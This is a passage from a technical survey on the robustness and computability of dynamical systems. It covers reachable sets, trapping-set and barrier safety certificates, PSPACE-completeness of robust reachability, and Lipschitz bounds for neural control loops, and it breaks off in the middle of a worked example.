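Both theorems link robustness to computability, but their algorithms start from different information. In Collins's theorem, a single machine must work for every system. It reads a name of the map and a name of the initial set, so at any moment it has read only a finite list of boxes. Bournez and colleagues fix one computable system and vary only the input word, so facts about that system, such as a bound on its Lipschitz constant, can be built into the program.

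| | Theorem on reachable sets | Theorem on languages |
|---|---|---|
| Input | names of the map and the initial set | a word |
| Known in advance | only that the map is continuous | the whole system |
| Meaning of "robust" | small errors add nothing to the closure of the reachable set | small errors change the answer for no word |
| Result for a robust system | the machine computes the reachable set | an algorithm decides the language |
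| Result for other systems | no machine can compute the upper list from names | none, and the language may still be decidable |

A single non-robust system can therefore have a computable reachable set. Small errors can take the quartic map f₀(x) = x + x² − 9x⁴ from −1/4 to 1/3, but without errors its states x₀ = −1/4, x₁, x₂, … increase towards 0, so all states after step n lie between xₙ and 0. A program written for f₀ can cover the closure of the reachable set with tiny boxes around the first n states and one box slightly larger than [xₙ, 0], which is about 0.01 long after 100 steps. The program can then produce the upper list as well as the lower one. It relies on the parameter being exactly 0, and its covers would be wrong for any positive value.

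The converse theorem of 2013 concerns languages, not individual systems. The identity map is not robust, although the language it recognises is empty and therefore decidable. The equivalence between robustness and decidability described in the abstract of *Computation with perturbed dynamical systems* therefore does not hold for individual systems.

The reachable set is robust only if small errors add no new states anywhere. The answer to a particular question can be robust even if small errors add states, as long as those states don't change the answer. For example, if the states from 0.1 upwards are unsafe for f₀, the system is safe but that answer is not robust. If only the states from 0.5 upwards are unsafe, the answer is robust even though the reachable set is not.

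### Checking a single safety question

Let f be a continuous map on a closed, bounded box, and let X₀ be a compact set of initial states. Let the unsafe set U be a finite union of open boxes with rational corners, at a positive distance from X₀. A machine given names of f and X₀ can run two searches in parallel. One computes the states reached after 1, 2, 3, … steps and halts when some of them lie in U. The other lists trapping sets made of boxes and halts when it finds one that is disjoint from the closure of U.

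If either search halts, the answer is correct, and it stays the same for every map close enough to f. In the first case, a trajectory enters the open set U after some number n of steps, and a small enough change in f moves the nth state so little that it stays in U. In the second case, f maps the closure of the trapping set into its interior, and every map close enough to f does the same.

Suppose that neither search halts. Then no trajectory enters U, but the chain-reachable set contains a point of the closure of U, since otherwise a suitable trapping set would exist. Hence, for every δ > 0, some chain with errors below δ leads from X₀ into U. As in the proof of Collins's theorem, we can turn this chain into an exact trajectory of a continuous map within δ of f. The system is safe under f but unsafe under this map, so its answer is not robust. Therefore, at least one of the two searches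 halts exactly when the answer is robust.

No machine can confirm the remaining, non-robust cases from approximations. Suppose a machine output "not robust" for f after reading finitely many pairs of boxes from the name of f. Some map close to f fits the same pairs and has a trajectory that enters U. The answer for that map is robust, so the same output would be wrong for it. If the searches have run for a week without halting, the user cannot tell whether they will ever halt.

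The same argument shows that robustness is common in a topological sense. For fixed X₀ and U, there are maps with a robust answer arbitrarily close to every map, and the answer stays robust for all maps close enough to those. The maps with a robust answer therefore form an open and dense set. In the quartic family, with everything from 0.1 upwards unsafe, 0 is the only parameter value near 0 for which the answer is not robust.

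An open and dense set can still have low probability. For example, we can put an open interval around every rational number between 0 and 1, with lengths that add up to 0.01. The union of these intervals is open and dense between 0 and 1 but covers at most 1 per cent of that range. The argument therefore does not give the probability that a randomly chosen system is robust.

Neumann (2025) argues in *Deciding Robust Instances of an Escape Problem for Dynamical Systems* that undecidability usually comes from instances on a decision boundary, where arbitrarily small changes alter the answer. A method that solves all the other instances therefore extends what computers can verify. Neumann proposes computable analysis as the framework for such methods.

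A system that recognises a language is harder to check, because the searches would have to halt for infinitely many words, which no finite run can confirm.

### Robustness from every initial state

Blanc writes that one does not usually expect sensitivity to infinitesimal disturbances in practice. Fitzsimmons and Liu (2020) are less optimistic in *A Necessary Condition on Chain Reachable Robustness of Dynamical Systems*. They report that they looked for a practical test that would guarantee robustness but did not find one. Instead, they proved that robustness is a very strong condition if it has to hold from every initial state.

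Their theorem concerns minimal sets, which are non-empty closed sets that the map sends into themselves and that contain no smaller set of this kind. Equilibria and cycles are the most common examples. A minimal set is stable if trajectories stay as close to it as we like, provided they start close enough.

Let f be a continuous map on a compact space that is connected, meaning it does not split into two separate closed parts. Suppose that the reachable set from each initial state is robust. Then every minimal set is stable, and either there is exactly one minimal set, which attracts every trajectory, or there are infinitely many, each with others arbitrarily close to it.

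To prove stability, take a state x and a distance ε > 0. Chains from x with small enough errors stay within ε of the reachable set of x. Otherwise, as the errors shrink, their endpoints would accumulate at a chain-reachable state outside the closure of that set. If a trajectory starts at a state y very close to x, replacing its first state with x gives a chain from x with one small error in the first step, so the trajectory also stays within ε of the reachable set of x. If x belongs to a minimal set A, the closure of its reachable set is A, so trajectories that start near A stay near A.

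Next, suppose that some minimal set A has no other minimal sets close to it, and let W be the set of all states whose trajectories come arbitrarily close to every point of A. W is open, because every state near A belongs to it, and if a trajectory enters this neighbourhood of A, so do all trajectories that start close enough to its initial state. W is also closed, because by the previous paragraph a small change in the initial state cannot add distant points to the reachable set. In a connected space, a non-empty set that is both open and closed is the whole space. Every trajectory therefore approaches A, so A is the only minimal set.

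Fitzsimmons and Liu give the example of f(x) = x² on [0, 1], which has equilibria at 0 and 1. A system that starts at exactly 1 stays there, but an error of one millionth can bring it below 1/2 after twenty steps. The chain-reachable set from 1 is the whole interval.

Many useful devices fail the condition. A damped pendulum fails because its upright equilibrium is unstable. A light switch also fails, because it has two stable resting positions and the theorem allows only one minimal set or infinitely many on a connected space. The same applies to any continuous device that stores a bit this way. Fitzsimmons and Liu call robustness "an unusable condition on any dynamics suspected of having unstable behavior".

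They also conclude that if an analytic map on an interval has only equilibria as minimal sets and is robust from every state, it either leaves every state unchanged or has a single attracting equilibrium. We can rule out the first possibility, because under the identity map arbitrarily small errors can move a state anywhere in the interval.

As a starting point for a sufficient condition, Fitzsimmons and Liu suggest maps that never increase distances. The map that leaves every state unchanged has this property, so the property alone does not guarantee robustness. It is enough, however, if the map shrinks all distances by at least a fixed factor λ < 1. Errors of up to ε per step then add up to at most

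ε(1 + λ + λ² + …) = ε/(1 − λ).

For λ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, the state stays within 0.01 of the exact trajectory. This bound tends to 0 as ε does, so the reachable set is robust from every compact initial set.

### One question about one initial set

A safety question usually concerns one initial set, and the answer can be robust even if the system has unstable equilibria elsewhere. For the map x², robustness fails only from the initial state 1. From 1/2, the state moves to 1/4, then 1/16, and approaches the stable equilibrium 0. The initial set [0, 0.9] also causes no problem, because the map sends it into [0, 0.81] and errors of less than 0.09 cannot take the state out of [0, 0.9].

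Robustness can hold even when the initial set contains an unstable equilibrium. If the initial set is [0.9, 1], for example, trajectories that start just below 1 already visit all the states that small errors could add, so the closure of the reachable set is [0, 1], the same as the chain-reachable set.

The same happens in the plane with a map that halves y and doubles x, except that x stops at −1 and 1. From the initial state (0, 1), the system approaches the origin along the y-axis, and small errors can then carry it away along the x-axis in either direction. If the initial value of x can be anywhere between −0.01 and 0.01, exact trajectories also leave in both directions, and the reachable set is robust. Engineers who know the initial state only to within some tolerance also have a range of possible initial states.

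A larger initial set does not always make the system robust. For f₀ with initial set [−0.25, −0.2], every exact trajectory still approaches 0 from below, but small errors can take the state past 0. The non-robustness here comes from the parameter value, not the initial state.

Engineers often add an error of size δ to the model and prove that the enlarged system is safe, which implies that the original system is safe. Fitzsimmons and Liu point out that if the reachable set is robust and stays at least some distance ε > 0 from the unsafe states, then the enlarged system is also safe for some δ > 0. The technique therefore has to succeed eventually as δ is reduced. Without robustness, the enlarged system can be unsafe for every δ > 0 even when the original system keeps such a distance, as happens for f₀ if the states from 0.1 upwards are unsafe.

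### Why the space must be bounded

On an unbounded space, a system can withstand errors of a fixed size and still recognise an undecidable language. Graça and Zhong describe such a system in *Robust Non-Computability of Dynamical Systems and Computability of Robust Dynamical Systems* (2023). They number the tape symbols from 0 to 9, with 0 for the blank, and store a configuration of a Turing machine in three whole numbers. The first holds the tape from the head to the right, the second holds the tape to the left of the head, and the third is the control state. If the head is over the symbol 3, followed by 1 and 4, the first number is 3 + 1·10 + 4·100 = 413.

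The machine's table defines a map on these triples of whole numbers, which Graça and Zhong extend to a smooth map on three-dimensional space. To correct errors, they use the function

σ(x) = x − 0.2 sin(2πx),

which leaves whole numbers unchanged and moves nearby numbers towards them. For example, it sends 7.2 to about 7.01. By applying σ several times per step, they can make the map shrink any error of up to 1/4 by a chosen factor λ < 1.

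Suppose the error before a step is at most η, where η ≤ 1/4, and the step adds a new error of at most (1 − λ)η. The error afterwards is at most λη + (1 − λ)η = η, so it stays within η at every step. With λ = 1/4 and η = 1/8, the system tolerates a new error of up to 3/32, or about 0.09, at each step. It can therefore simulate a universal Turing machine with the same error bound for all inputs. The proof of Bournez and colleagues does not apply, because it would need infinitely many cells to cover the space.

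Replacing each coordinate x with (2/π) arctan x, which lies between −1 and 1, compresses the unbounded space into a bounded one and shrinks the permitted errors. Near x = 1,000,000, the code of a seven-symbol tape, an error of 0.09 becomes about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. It becomes even smaller for longer tapes, so no fixed error is small enough for all of them. Bournez and colleagues therefore regard a fixed error on an unbounded space as the counterpart of an infinitesimal error on a bounded one. They consider it excessively artificial to require only infinitesimal errors on an unbounded space.

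### Basins of attraction

Graça and Zhong use their simulation to study the basins of attraction of sinks. A sink is an equilibrium that attracts all nearby states exponentially fast and persists under small changes in the system. Its basin is the set of all initial states whose trajectories converge to the sink.

The construction uses a universal machine that erases its tape before halting, so that it has only one halting configuration, and a map for which this configuration is a sink. Let p be the code of some initial configuration. If the machine halts from that configuration, all states within 1/8 of p belong to the basin of the sink; otherwise, none do. The distance from p to the nearest state outside the basin is therefore at least 1/8 if the machine halts and 0 if it does not. An algorithm that computed the basin could tell these cases apart and solve the halting problem, so the basin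 is not computable.

If another map and its derivatives are close enough to those of the original, the new map has a sink near the original one, and the basin of this sink is also uncomputable.

Graça and Zhong also construct a differential equation with this property. Its seven variables encode two copies of the configuration and a clock. During the first half of each time unit, one copy stays fixed while the other moves to the next configuration. In the second half, the copy that stayed fixed moves to match the other. Once the machine halts, the clock variable returns to 0, so the whole system can come to rest at a sink.

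This result is consistent with the theorem that robust systems decide only decidable questions, because that theorem requires a bounded space. Collins's theorem shows more precisely why boundedness matters. If the machine loops forever on a limited stretch of tape, the chain-reachable set is compact, and a search for trapping sets can confirm that the initial state is outside the basin. But if it uses more and more tape, the chain-reachable set is unbounded, and no trapping set contains it.

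Graça and Zhong also prove that an algorithm can compute the basins of all sinks for structurally stable differential equations on a closed disc in the plane whose velocities point inwards at the edge. Such a system has only finitely many equilibria and cycles. The algorithm encloses each equilibrium in a small square and each cycle in a thin ring, then follows the trajectory from a given state until it enters a square or ring that it cannot leave. This does not work for equilibria and cycles that repel nearby states, or for the curves of states that converge to a saddle (an equilibrium that attracts along one curve and repels along another), so the algorithm approximates these separately. Structurally stable systems are open and dense among the smooth systems of this kind.

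In the title of their paper, "robust" means structurally stable, which is different from being robust from every initial state. A structurally stable system can have two sinks with a saddle between them, a configuration that the theorem of Fitzsimmons and Liu excludes. The outcome is robust from any state inside a basin, but from a state on one of the curves that lead to the saddle, arbitrarily small errors determine which sink the system approaches. The algorithm can draw each basin to any accuracy without deciding which side of the boundary every state lies on, so this result does not contradict Collins's theorem either.

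### How many smooth systems can simulate a computer

A smooth map on a bounded space can simulate a universal Turing machine if the permitted error may shrink during the computation, as Cotler and Rezchikov proved for a disc. They conjecture that a generic smooth map cannot do this, but so far they have proved this only under strong additional assumptions about how one reads the machine's configuration from the state.

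The proof that structurally stable maps cannot simulate a universal machine uses a counting argument. For any n, a universal machine can imitate a trivial machine that has n configurations and never leaves the one it starts in. To simulate this, the map needs n separate closed regions, and a trajectory that starts in one must keep returning to it. The long-term motion of a structurally stable map takes place on finitely many basic sets, and each region must contain at least one whole basic set. The simulation is therefore impossible when n is larger than the number of basic sets.

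For structurally stable maps of an interval that are smooth and smoothly invertible, Cotler and Rezchikov also bound the running time. If such a map simulates a machine at a constant speed and with a simple enough encoding, every halting computation on an input of length n takes at most a constant multiple of D^(2ⁿ) steps, for some constant D. This bound is enormous even for short inputs, but it makes the halting problem for these machines decidable.

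Even if their conjecture is true, reachable sets need not be robust. For example, the map f₀ is increasing on [−1/3, 1/3] and has only three equilibria there, so it cannot keep even four configurations apart in this way, but its reachable set from −1/4 is still not robust.

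## Safety certificates and the precision needed to find them

If a system is safe and stays safe under small errors, a trapping set gives a finite proof of its safety. A trapping set contains the initial states X₀, and the map f sends its closure into its interior. If the set consists of finitely many boxes with rational corners, we can write it down as a list of fractions. Anyone can check this list without trusting the program that produced it, but finding it can require very high precision.

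The margin of a bounded trapping set is the distance from the image of its closure to the states outside the set. This margin is always positive, and a state that starts in the set never leaves it if the error at each step is smaller than the margin.

For example, take the map f(x) = x/2 + 1/4 with initial states [0, 1/4], and suppose that all states at or above 0.6 are unsafe. The interval (−0.1, 0.6) is a trapping set, since f sends [−0.1, 0.6] to [0.2, 0.55]. Its margin is 0.05, the distance from 0.55 to 0.6. No trapping set that avoids the unsafe states has a larger margin, because a constant error of more than 0.05 per step eventually takes the state past 0.6.

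### From robust safety to a list of boxes

We call a system robustly safe if, for some ε > 0, errors below ε never take it to an unsafe state. Suppose that the chain-reachable set is compact and that the unsafe set U lies at a positive distance from X₀. Then the system is robustly safe if and only if some finite union of rational boxes is a trapping set that contains no unsafe state.

If such a union exists, its margin is a suitable ε. For the other direction, Collins showed that a compact chain-reachable set is the intersection of all trapping sets, and that every open set around it contains a trapping set. Suppose that errors below ε never lead to U. Then no point z in the closure of U is chain-reachable. Otherwise, a chain with errors below ε/2 would lead to z, and we could shift the chain's last state by less than ε/2 into U. The complement of the closure of U is therefore an open set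 around the chain-reachable set, so it contains a trapping set W.

We can replace W, which may have a complicated shape, with a finite union of rational boxes. Let K be the union of X₀ and the image of the closure of W under f. K is a compact subset of W, so we can cover it with finitely many open rational boxes whose closures lie in W. Let V be the union of these boxes. The closure of V lies in W, so f maps it into K, which V contains. V is therefore a trapping set, and it contains no unsafe state because it lies in W.

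To check a list of boxes, a machine has to confirm that the boxes cover X₀, that they contain no unsafe state, and that f maps the closure of each box into V, the union of the boxes. Only the last condition involves the motion, and it covers a single step, but together the three conditions prove safety for all time. If f has a known Lipschitz constant K, the machine can divide the boxes into cells of side s. For each cell, it computes a point c within s of the image of the cell's centre and tests whether all points within Ks/2 + s of c lie in V. These points include the image of the whole cell, so if every test succeeds, V is a trapping set.

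Every test succeeds if the margin is larger than (K/2 + 2)s, because all the tested points are within this distance of the image of the centre. For K = 2 and a margin of 0.01, cells of side 0.003 are small enough. If the list comes with a claimed margin, the machine can choose s to suit it, and the check always ends by either confirming the trapping set or refuting the claim. Without a claimed margin, the machine has to keep reducing s, and it runs forever if the image of V's closure touches the edge of V.

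Trying all lists of boxes is a slow way to find a certificate. Neumann's algorithm instead builds one around the trajectory. It covers the first N states with a set O and computes a set O′ that contains f(O). If O lies inside the safe region and O′ lies inside O, the algorithm stops. Otherwise, it repeats this with more states and greater accuracy. Neumann proves that a program written for a particular safe set or starting point cannot succeed on more maps than this general algorithm.

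The algorithm can fail on very simple systems if the safe set is unbounded. The map x ↦ 2x, started at 1, never leaves the safe set x ≥ 0, but it sends no non-empty compact set into that set's own interior, so the algorithm has no certificate to find. For affine maps, Neumann avoids this problem by first compressing the unbounded space into a bounded one.

### Witnesses that one point cannot reach another

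Blanc and Bournez define certificates for pairs of points. The statement "x reaches y" is ε-far from true if some set R contains x but not y, and also contains every state within ε of f(R). They call R a witness at level ε. For maps that send rational points to rational points, they prove that the system is robust if and only if, for all rational x and y, "x reaches y" is either true or ε-far from true for some ε > 0.

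The proof uses the set of states that the system can reach from x with errors below ε. This set contains every state within ε of its own image, so it is a witness if it does not contain y. Conversely, a perturbed trajectory cannot leave a witness, so every witness contains this set. A witness at level ε therefore exists exactly when errors below ε cannot take the system from x to y. Robustness means that for every y that x does not reach, there is some ε such that errors below ε cannot take the system from x to y.

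This definition is stricter than Collins's. Starting from 0, the map x/2 + 1/4 approaches 1/2 but never reaches it, whereas an arbitrarily small error is enough to reach it. The map is therefore not robust under this definition, although its reachable set is robust under Collins's because he takes the closure.

The cell automaton from the theorem on robust systems also produces witnesses. If errors below ε cannot take the system from x to y, we cover the space with balls of radius below δ, where δ < ε/(2K + 4). The balls reachable from x through the links then form a witness at level δ. For K = 2, the finite witness tolerates slightly less than one eighth of the error that the system tolerates.

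### Formulas that are true up to δ

Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Decidability over the Reals*, apply the same idea to logical formulas. Their formulas combine inequalities between computable functions using "and", "or", "for all x" and "there is an x", where each variable ranges over a bounded interval. The δ-strengthening of a formula replaces every t > 0 with t > δ, and every t ≥ 0 with t ≥ δ. They prove that there is an algorithm that takes any such formula and any rational δ > 0, always halts, and correctly reports either that the formula is true or that its δ-strengthening is false.

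If a formula is true but its δ-strengthening is false, both answers are correct and the algorithm may return either. Whenever it returns "true", the formula is true. A user who takes the other answer to mean that the formula is false can be wrong only if a perturbation of size δ changes the formula's truth.

To see why the algorithm always halts, we turn the formula into a number. The statement that some x between 0 and 1 satisfies t(x) > 0 is true exactly when the maximum of t on this interval is positive. Similarly, "for all" becomes a minimum over an interval, "and" becomes the smaller of two numbers, and "or" becomes the larger. A machine can compute all of these, so it can compute a number v for the whole formula. The formula is true if v > 0, and its strengthening is false if v < δ. The machine computes v to within δ/4 and compares the result with δ/2, so it never has to test whether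 v is exactly 0.

*Revisiting the Complexity of Stability of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014) uses the opposite change, the δ-weakening, which replaces t ≥ 0 with t ≥ −δ. A system reaches U from X₀ in n steps if there are states x₀, …, xₙ such that x₀ is in X₀, xₙ is in U, and each xᵢ₊₁ equals f(xᵢ). We can write the last condition as −‖xᵢ₊₁ − f(xᵢ)‖ ≥ 0. Weakening it allows xᵢ₊₁ to be up to δ away from f(xᵢ), so the weakened formula describes chains with errors of up to δ. The algorithm then returns either that no trajectory reaches U in n steps, or that there is such a chain whose ends are within a similar tolerance of X₀ and U. *δ-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (2014) extends this method to systems with switches and calls the second outcome "δ-unsafe".

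For example, let f₀(x) = x + x² − 9x⁴ start at −1/4, let all states x ≥ 0.1 be unsafe, and let δ = 0.0001. Errors of this size need about 300 steps to bring the state to 0.1. For n = 100, the algorithm must therefore return that the system is safe, but for n = 400 it may return "δ-unsafe", even though the exact system never passes 0.

Each of these formulas covers a fixed number of steps. Blanc and Bournez point out that the logic of Gao and colleagues is not expressive enough for their own results, which concern trajectories of any length. Trapping sets partly overcome this limitation, because a single formula with bounded variables can express the condition that a particular union of boxes is a trapping set. If that formula is true, the system is safe for all time.

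Other work turns certificates into formal proofs. *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (2026) presents a logical calculus that is complete for the robust reachability properties of hybrid systems. According to *Differential Equations as Fixpoints and Games*, searching for a proof also decides robust safety properties of differential equations over bounded time.

### Barrier certificates

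Engineers often use a function, instead of a list of boxes, to describe a set that the system cannot leave. A barrier certificate for the differential equation x′ = f(x) is a differentiable function β that is at least 0 on the initial states, is at most 0 on the unsafe states, and increases along trajectories wherever β = 0. A trajectory starts with β ≥ 0, and β never becomes negative because it increases whenever it equals 0. To check the last condition, we only need the derivative of β in the direction f(x), so we don't have to solve the differential equation.

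Some safe systems have no barrier certificate. For example, the solution of x′ = x² that starts at −1 approaches 0, so it never reaches the unsafe states x ≥ 0.1. A barrier certificate β would have to be at least 0 at −1, at most 0 at 0.1, and increasing along the motion wherever it equals 0. The first two conditions force β to equal 0 at some point where its slope is zero or negative. The state never moves left, so β does not increase along the motion there, which violates the third condition. If the equation is x′ = x² − 0.0001 instead, β(x) = −x is a barrier certificate, because its only zero is at x = 0, where the state moves left and β increases.

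The second equation differs from the first in its robustness. Ratschan (2017) proved in *Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates* that every robustly safe system x′ = f(x) with smooth f has a barrier certificate, provided the set of safe states is bounded and the closures of the initial set and the unsafe set are disjoint. Earlier theorems of this kind needed further conditions on the system.

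For the proof, let V be the set of states the system can reach with velocity errors of up to ε, where ε is small enough that V contains no unsafe state. An exact trajectory can cross the edge of V only once. If it crossed twice, small errors could move the system from a state in V near the first crossing onto the trajectory, and later from the trajectory to a state outside V near the second crossing. This is impossible because V contains every state that such errors can reach. Near the edge of V, Ratschan can therefore define ν(x) as the time since the trajectory through x entered V, counted as negative if it has yet to enter. This function grows at rate 1 along every trajectory and equals 0 on the edge. Robustness also makes it continuous, and Ratschan obtains β by approximating it with a smooth function.

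Computing V exactly could take unlimited time. Ratschan's second theorem, which also assumes that the set of safe states is bounded, gives a certificate made up of states that the system can reach in a finite time. For every Δ > 0, there is a time t that gives such a certificate. It consists of all states the system can reach by running for up to time t with errors of up to ε, and then for up to Δ longer with errors of up to ε/2. The system cannot leave this set with errors of up to ε/2, so the certificate keeps half of the original tolerance.

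The usual condition for maps is weaker. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), where a language model proposes certificates for a solver or proof checker to verify, β(f(x)) only has to be at least 0 whenever β(x) is. *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) states that a discrete-time system has a barrier certificate exactly when it is safe. This is easy to see if β can be any function, because we can let β be 1 on the reachable set and −1 elsewhere. But evaluating this β requires already knowing which states the system can reach.

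A simple polynomial can certify the safety of a map that is not robustly safe. For f₀ with initial state −1/4, let β(x) = −x(x + 1/3). Then β(x) ≥ 0 exactly when x is in [−1/3, 0], and f₀ maps that interval into itself, so β certifies that the state never reaches 0.1. However, f₀ fixes the endpoint 0, so an arbitrarily small perturbation of the map can send that point outside the interval. A machine can verify this certificate algebraically if it is given that the map's parameter is exactly 0, but not if it has only approximate data.

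### Searching a fine grid in little memory

The smaller the error a system tolerates, the finer the grid must be. Dividing the unit cube in d dimensions into cells of side 2⁻ᵐ gives 2ᵈᵐ cells. For d = 3 and m = 20, this is about 10¹⁸ cells, and storing one bit for each would take about 144,000 terabytes.

Blanc and Bournez avoid storing the grid with Walter Savitch's method. To find out whether links lead from cell A to cell B in at most 2ᵗ steps, a program tries every cell C as a midpoint. For each C, it checks whether links lead from A to C, and then from C to B, in at most 2ᵗ⁻¹ steps each. It does these two checks in the same way, one after the other, and reuses the same memory.

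A path that never repeats a cell has fewer than 2ᵈᵐ steps, so the program can start with t = dm. It then has about dm levels of questions. At each level it stores the positions of three cells, each of which takes dm bits. For d = 3 and m = 20, this comes to 60 · 180 = 10,800 bits, or less than two kilobytes. Saving memory this way makes the program slow, because trying every midpoint at every level can take more than 10¹¹⁰⁰ steps.

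PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve using memory polynomial in the input length n. For reachability, the input consists of the points x and y. Blanc and Bournez assume that f is Lipschitz and computable in polynomial time, and that the state space is a closed rational box. They call the system polynomially robust if there is a polynomial p such that errors of size 2⁻ᵖ⁽ⁿ⁾ never change the answer for inputs of length n.

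To decide whether x reaches y, we choose m so that 2⁻ᵐ is below 2⁻ᵖ⁽ⁿ⁾/(2K + 4). For K = 4, we can take m = p(n) + 4. If x reaches y, the links lead from the cell of x to the cell of y. Conversely, if the links connect these cells in that direction, the system can go from x to y with errors below 2⁻ᵖ⁽ⁿ⁾, so by assumption x also reaches y without errors. The search needs memory roughly proportional to (dm)², which is polynomial in n, so the problem is in PSPACE.

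### Every problem in PSPACE is a robust reachability problem

Blanc and Bournez also prove a converse, that every problem in PSPACE can be translated into reachability for a polynomially robust piecewise affine map. Their proof encodes the tape as a binary fraction. Blanc gives a more detailed proof in *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems*, using the base-4 encoding with the digits 1 and 3. With this encoding, if a machine uses only S cells, the codes of two different configurations are at least 4⁻⁽ˢ⁺¹⁾ apart, so they remain distinguishable under a sufficiently small error.

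One might expect errors to grow out of control, because the map multiplies part of the state by 4 at every step. Blanc shows why they do not. When the head moves right, the map multiplies the error in the right-hand word by 4 and divides the error in the left-hand word by 4. A move to the left does the opposite. Since the head never moves more than S cells from an earlier position, these factors together never exceed 4ˢ, however long the machine runs. If the map imitates each step of the machine to within 2⁻ᵐ and noise adds an error of up to ε, the total error after t steps is at most

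(t + 1) · 4ˢ · (ε + 2⁻ᵐ).

If a machine with S cells halts, it does so within a number of steps at most exponential in S. Blanc concludes that an error of 2⁻ᑫ is harmless if q is 9S plus a constant, or about nine binary digits per cell. By this estimate, a tape of 27 cells needs at least 243 binary digits, compared with 53 in double-precision arithmetic. Blanc has the machine erase its tape before halting so that errors don't build up afterwards. The map then divides any remaining error in the tape coordinates by 4 at every step.

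A problem is PSPACE-complete if it is in PSPACE and every problem in PSPACE reduces to it. A reduction is a polynomial-time program that turns each instance of one problem into an instance of the other with the same answer. Blanc proves that reachability for polynomially robust maps is PSPACE-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in PSPACE. The proof turns a machine and its input into a map, an initial state and a small target box around the accepting configuration. The map combines addition, subtraction, division by 2 and by 3, and tanh.

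Blanc's definition requires that errors leave the answer unchanged for every pair of points, but the proof shows this only for the initial state and target that the reduction produces. The requirement fails for some other pairs. After the machine halts, the map divides the tape coordinates by 4 at every step, so a non-zero coordinate approaches 0 without reaching it, and a small error can make it reach 0. The complexity result still holds if we require robustness only for the pair in question, because the grid search relies on nothing more.

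The reduction builds a different map for each input length, because longer inputs require a more accurate simulation of the machine. In 2023, Blanc and Bournez left open whether differential equations on a compact space, with a simple encoding, can characterise PSPACE using the same equation for inputs of every length.

### Real data and continuous time

Ordinary reductions work on finite words, but a problem about real numbers may have a function as part of its input. A machine can use such a function as an oracle by writing down a word and receiving the function's value on that word. The permitted running time then depends on the length of the oracle's answers as well as the length of the input word. Blanc uses an existing notion of reduction for this setting, which consists of two polynomial-time procedures. One turns the function in the first problem into a function for the second. The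 other turns each input word for the first problem into an input word for the second that has the same answer.

With these second-order reductions, Blanc proves that robust reachability is complete for the corresponding version of PSPACE, in both discrete and continuous time. The continuous system keeps two copies of the state and updates them alternately, as in the differential equation of Graça and Zhong. Its clock is the pair of equations y′ = 2πz and z′ = −2πy, whose solution goes round a circle once per time unit. Rounding corrects small errors in each time unit, so they do not build up.

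Akitoshi Kawamura had already proved that solving Lipschitz differential equations is PSPACE-complete. Blanc's problem differs in that it asks a yes-or-no question about reachability and its input sets no time limit. Gao and colleagues also found PSPACE-completeness for their formulas when these include Lipschitz differential equations. If the formulas contain only arithmetic, exponentials and sines, and only quantifiers of the form "there is an x", deciding them up to δ is NP-complete. An NP-complete problem is as hard as any problem whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time.

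### Limits on time and length

Blanc and Bournez obtain polynomial time by limiting how long a computation stays reliable, rather than by limiting the system's precision as the PSPACE results do. They consider a Turing machine whose control state may change arbitrarily after a certain number of steps. Suppose that, for some polynomial p, noise that starts after p(n) steps never changes the answer for inputs of length n. If the machine is still running when the noise starts, the noise can make it accept, so the word must belong to the language. We can therefore run the machine for p(n) steps and answer "no" only if it has rejected the word by then. Blanc and Bournez suggest rejecting words that are still undecided, but their definition requires accepting them.

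For maps, Blanc and Bournez measure the length of a trajectory as the sum of the distances between successive states. A bound on this length limits the number of steps only if the steps cannot become too short. For example, the map x/2 + 1/4, started from 0, takes infinitely many steps with a total length of 1/2. Blanc and Bournez therefore require each step to have a length of at least 1/p, where p is a polynomial in the size of the current configuration. If every reachable target can then be reached along a trajectory of polynomial length, an algorithm can decide reachability in polynomial time by simulating polynomially many steps.

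They state that encoding the tape as a binary fraction meets this requirement, with steps of length at least 1/2. This is false when the head moves through a long row of ones without changing the control state, because the words on both sides of the head stay almost the same. With twenty ones on each side, their codes change by less than 10⁻⁶. We can repair the argument by giving the machine two copies of each control state, numbered with different whole numbers, and switching between the copies at every step. The control coordinate then changes by at least 1 each time.

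Blanc and Bournez cite a theorem of Bournez, Graça and Amaury Pouly that a problem is solvable in polynomial time exactly when a differential equation with a polynomial right-hand side solves it along a curve of polynomial length. In *The Complexity of Computing in Continuous Time* (2024), Blanc and Bournez proved a corresponding result for memory. A problem is solvable in polynomial space exactly when a numerically stable differential equation can simulate it with polynomial precision.

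## Which questions about a neural control loop can be answered from approximate data

A neural control loop has the form x′ = P(x, N(x)), where the network N computes the input u = N(x) and P gives the plant's next state. If a machine can evaluate P and N from approximations, it can evaluate the loop by passing a name of N(x) to P along with the name of x. Boche, Fojtik and colleagues note in *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (2024) that a network computes a computable map if its weights and activation function are computable.

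The loop is also Lipschitz if the plant and the network are. Suppose changing the state and the input changes the next state by at most A times the change in state plus B times the change in input, and N has Lipschitz constant Λ. If two states are a distance d apart, the network's outputs differ by at most Λd, so the next states differ by at most (A + BΛ)d. The loop therefore has Lipschitz constant K = A + BΛ, and both theorems apply to it on a closed, bounded box.

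To use the theorems, we need a value for Λ. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the network's layers gives an upper bound, but often a loose one. Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues developed an algorithm that computes intervals containing all the slopes of the network on small boxes (*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, 2022). The common activation function ReLU(x) = max(0, x) has no slope at 0, so the algorithm uses the interval [0, 1] there. They proved that the algorithm's bounds converge to the true Lipschitz constant for differentiable networks, and for ReLU networks whose weights avoid certain coincidences. The method is slow on large networks, since computing the constant of a ReLU network is NP-hard.

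### One loop with three different answers

Let the plant be x′ = min(1, x + u), which adds the input to the state and has a stop at 1. Let the controller be

N(x) = b + ½ReLU(x) + ½ReLU(−x),

where b is a small constant. The loop starts at −½, and all states from ¾ upwards are unsafe. One of the two ReLU terms is always 0, so N(x) = b + |x|/2. The loop therefore sends x to x/2 + b if x is negative, and to the smaller of 1 and 3x/2 + b otherwise. It maps the interval [−1, 1] into itself when b is small.

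The controller's slope is −½ or ½, so Λ = ½. The plant has A = B = 1, which gives K = 1.5. Multiplying the constants of the two layers would give Λ = 1 and K = 2.

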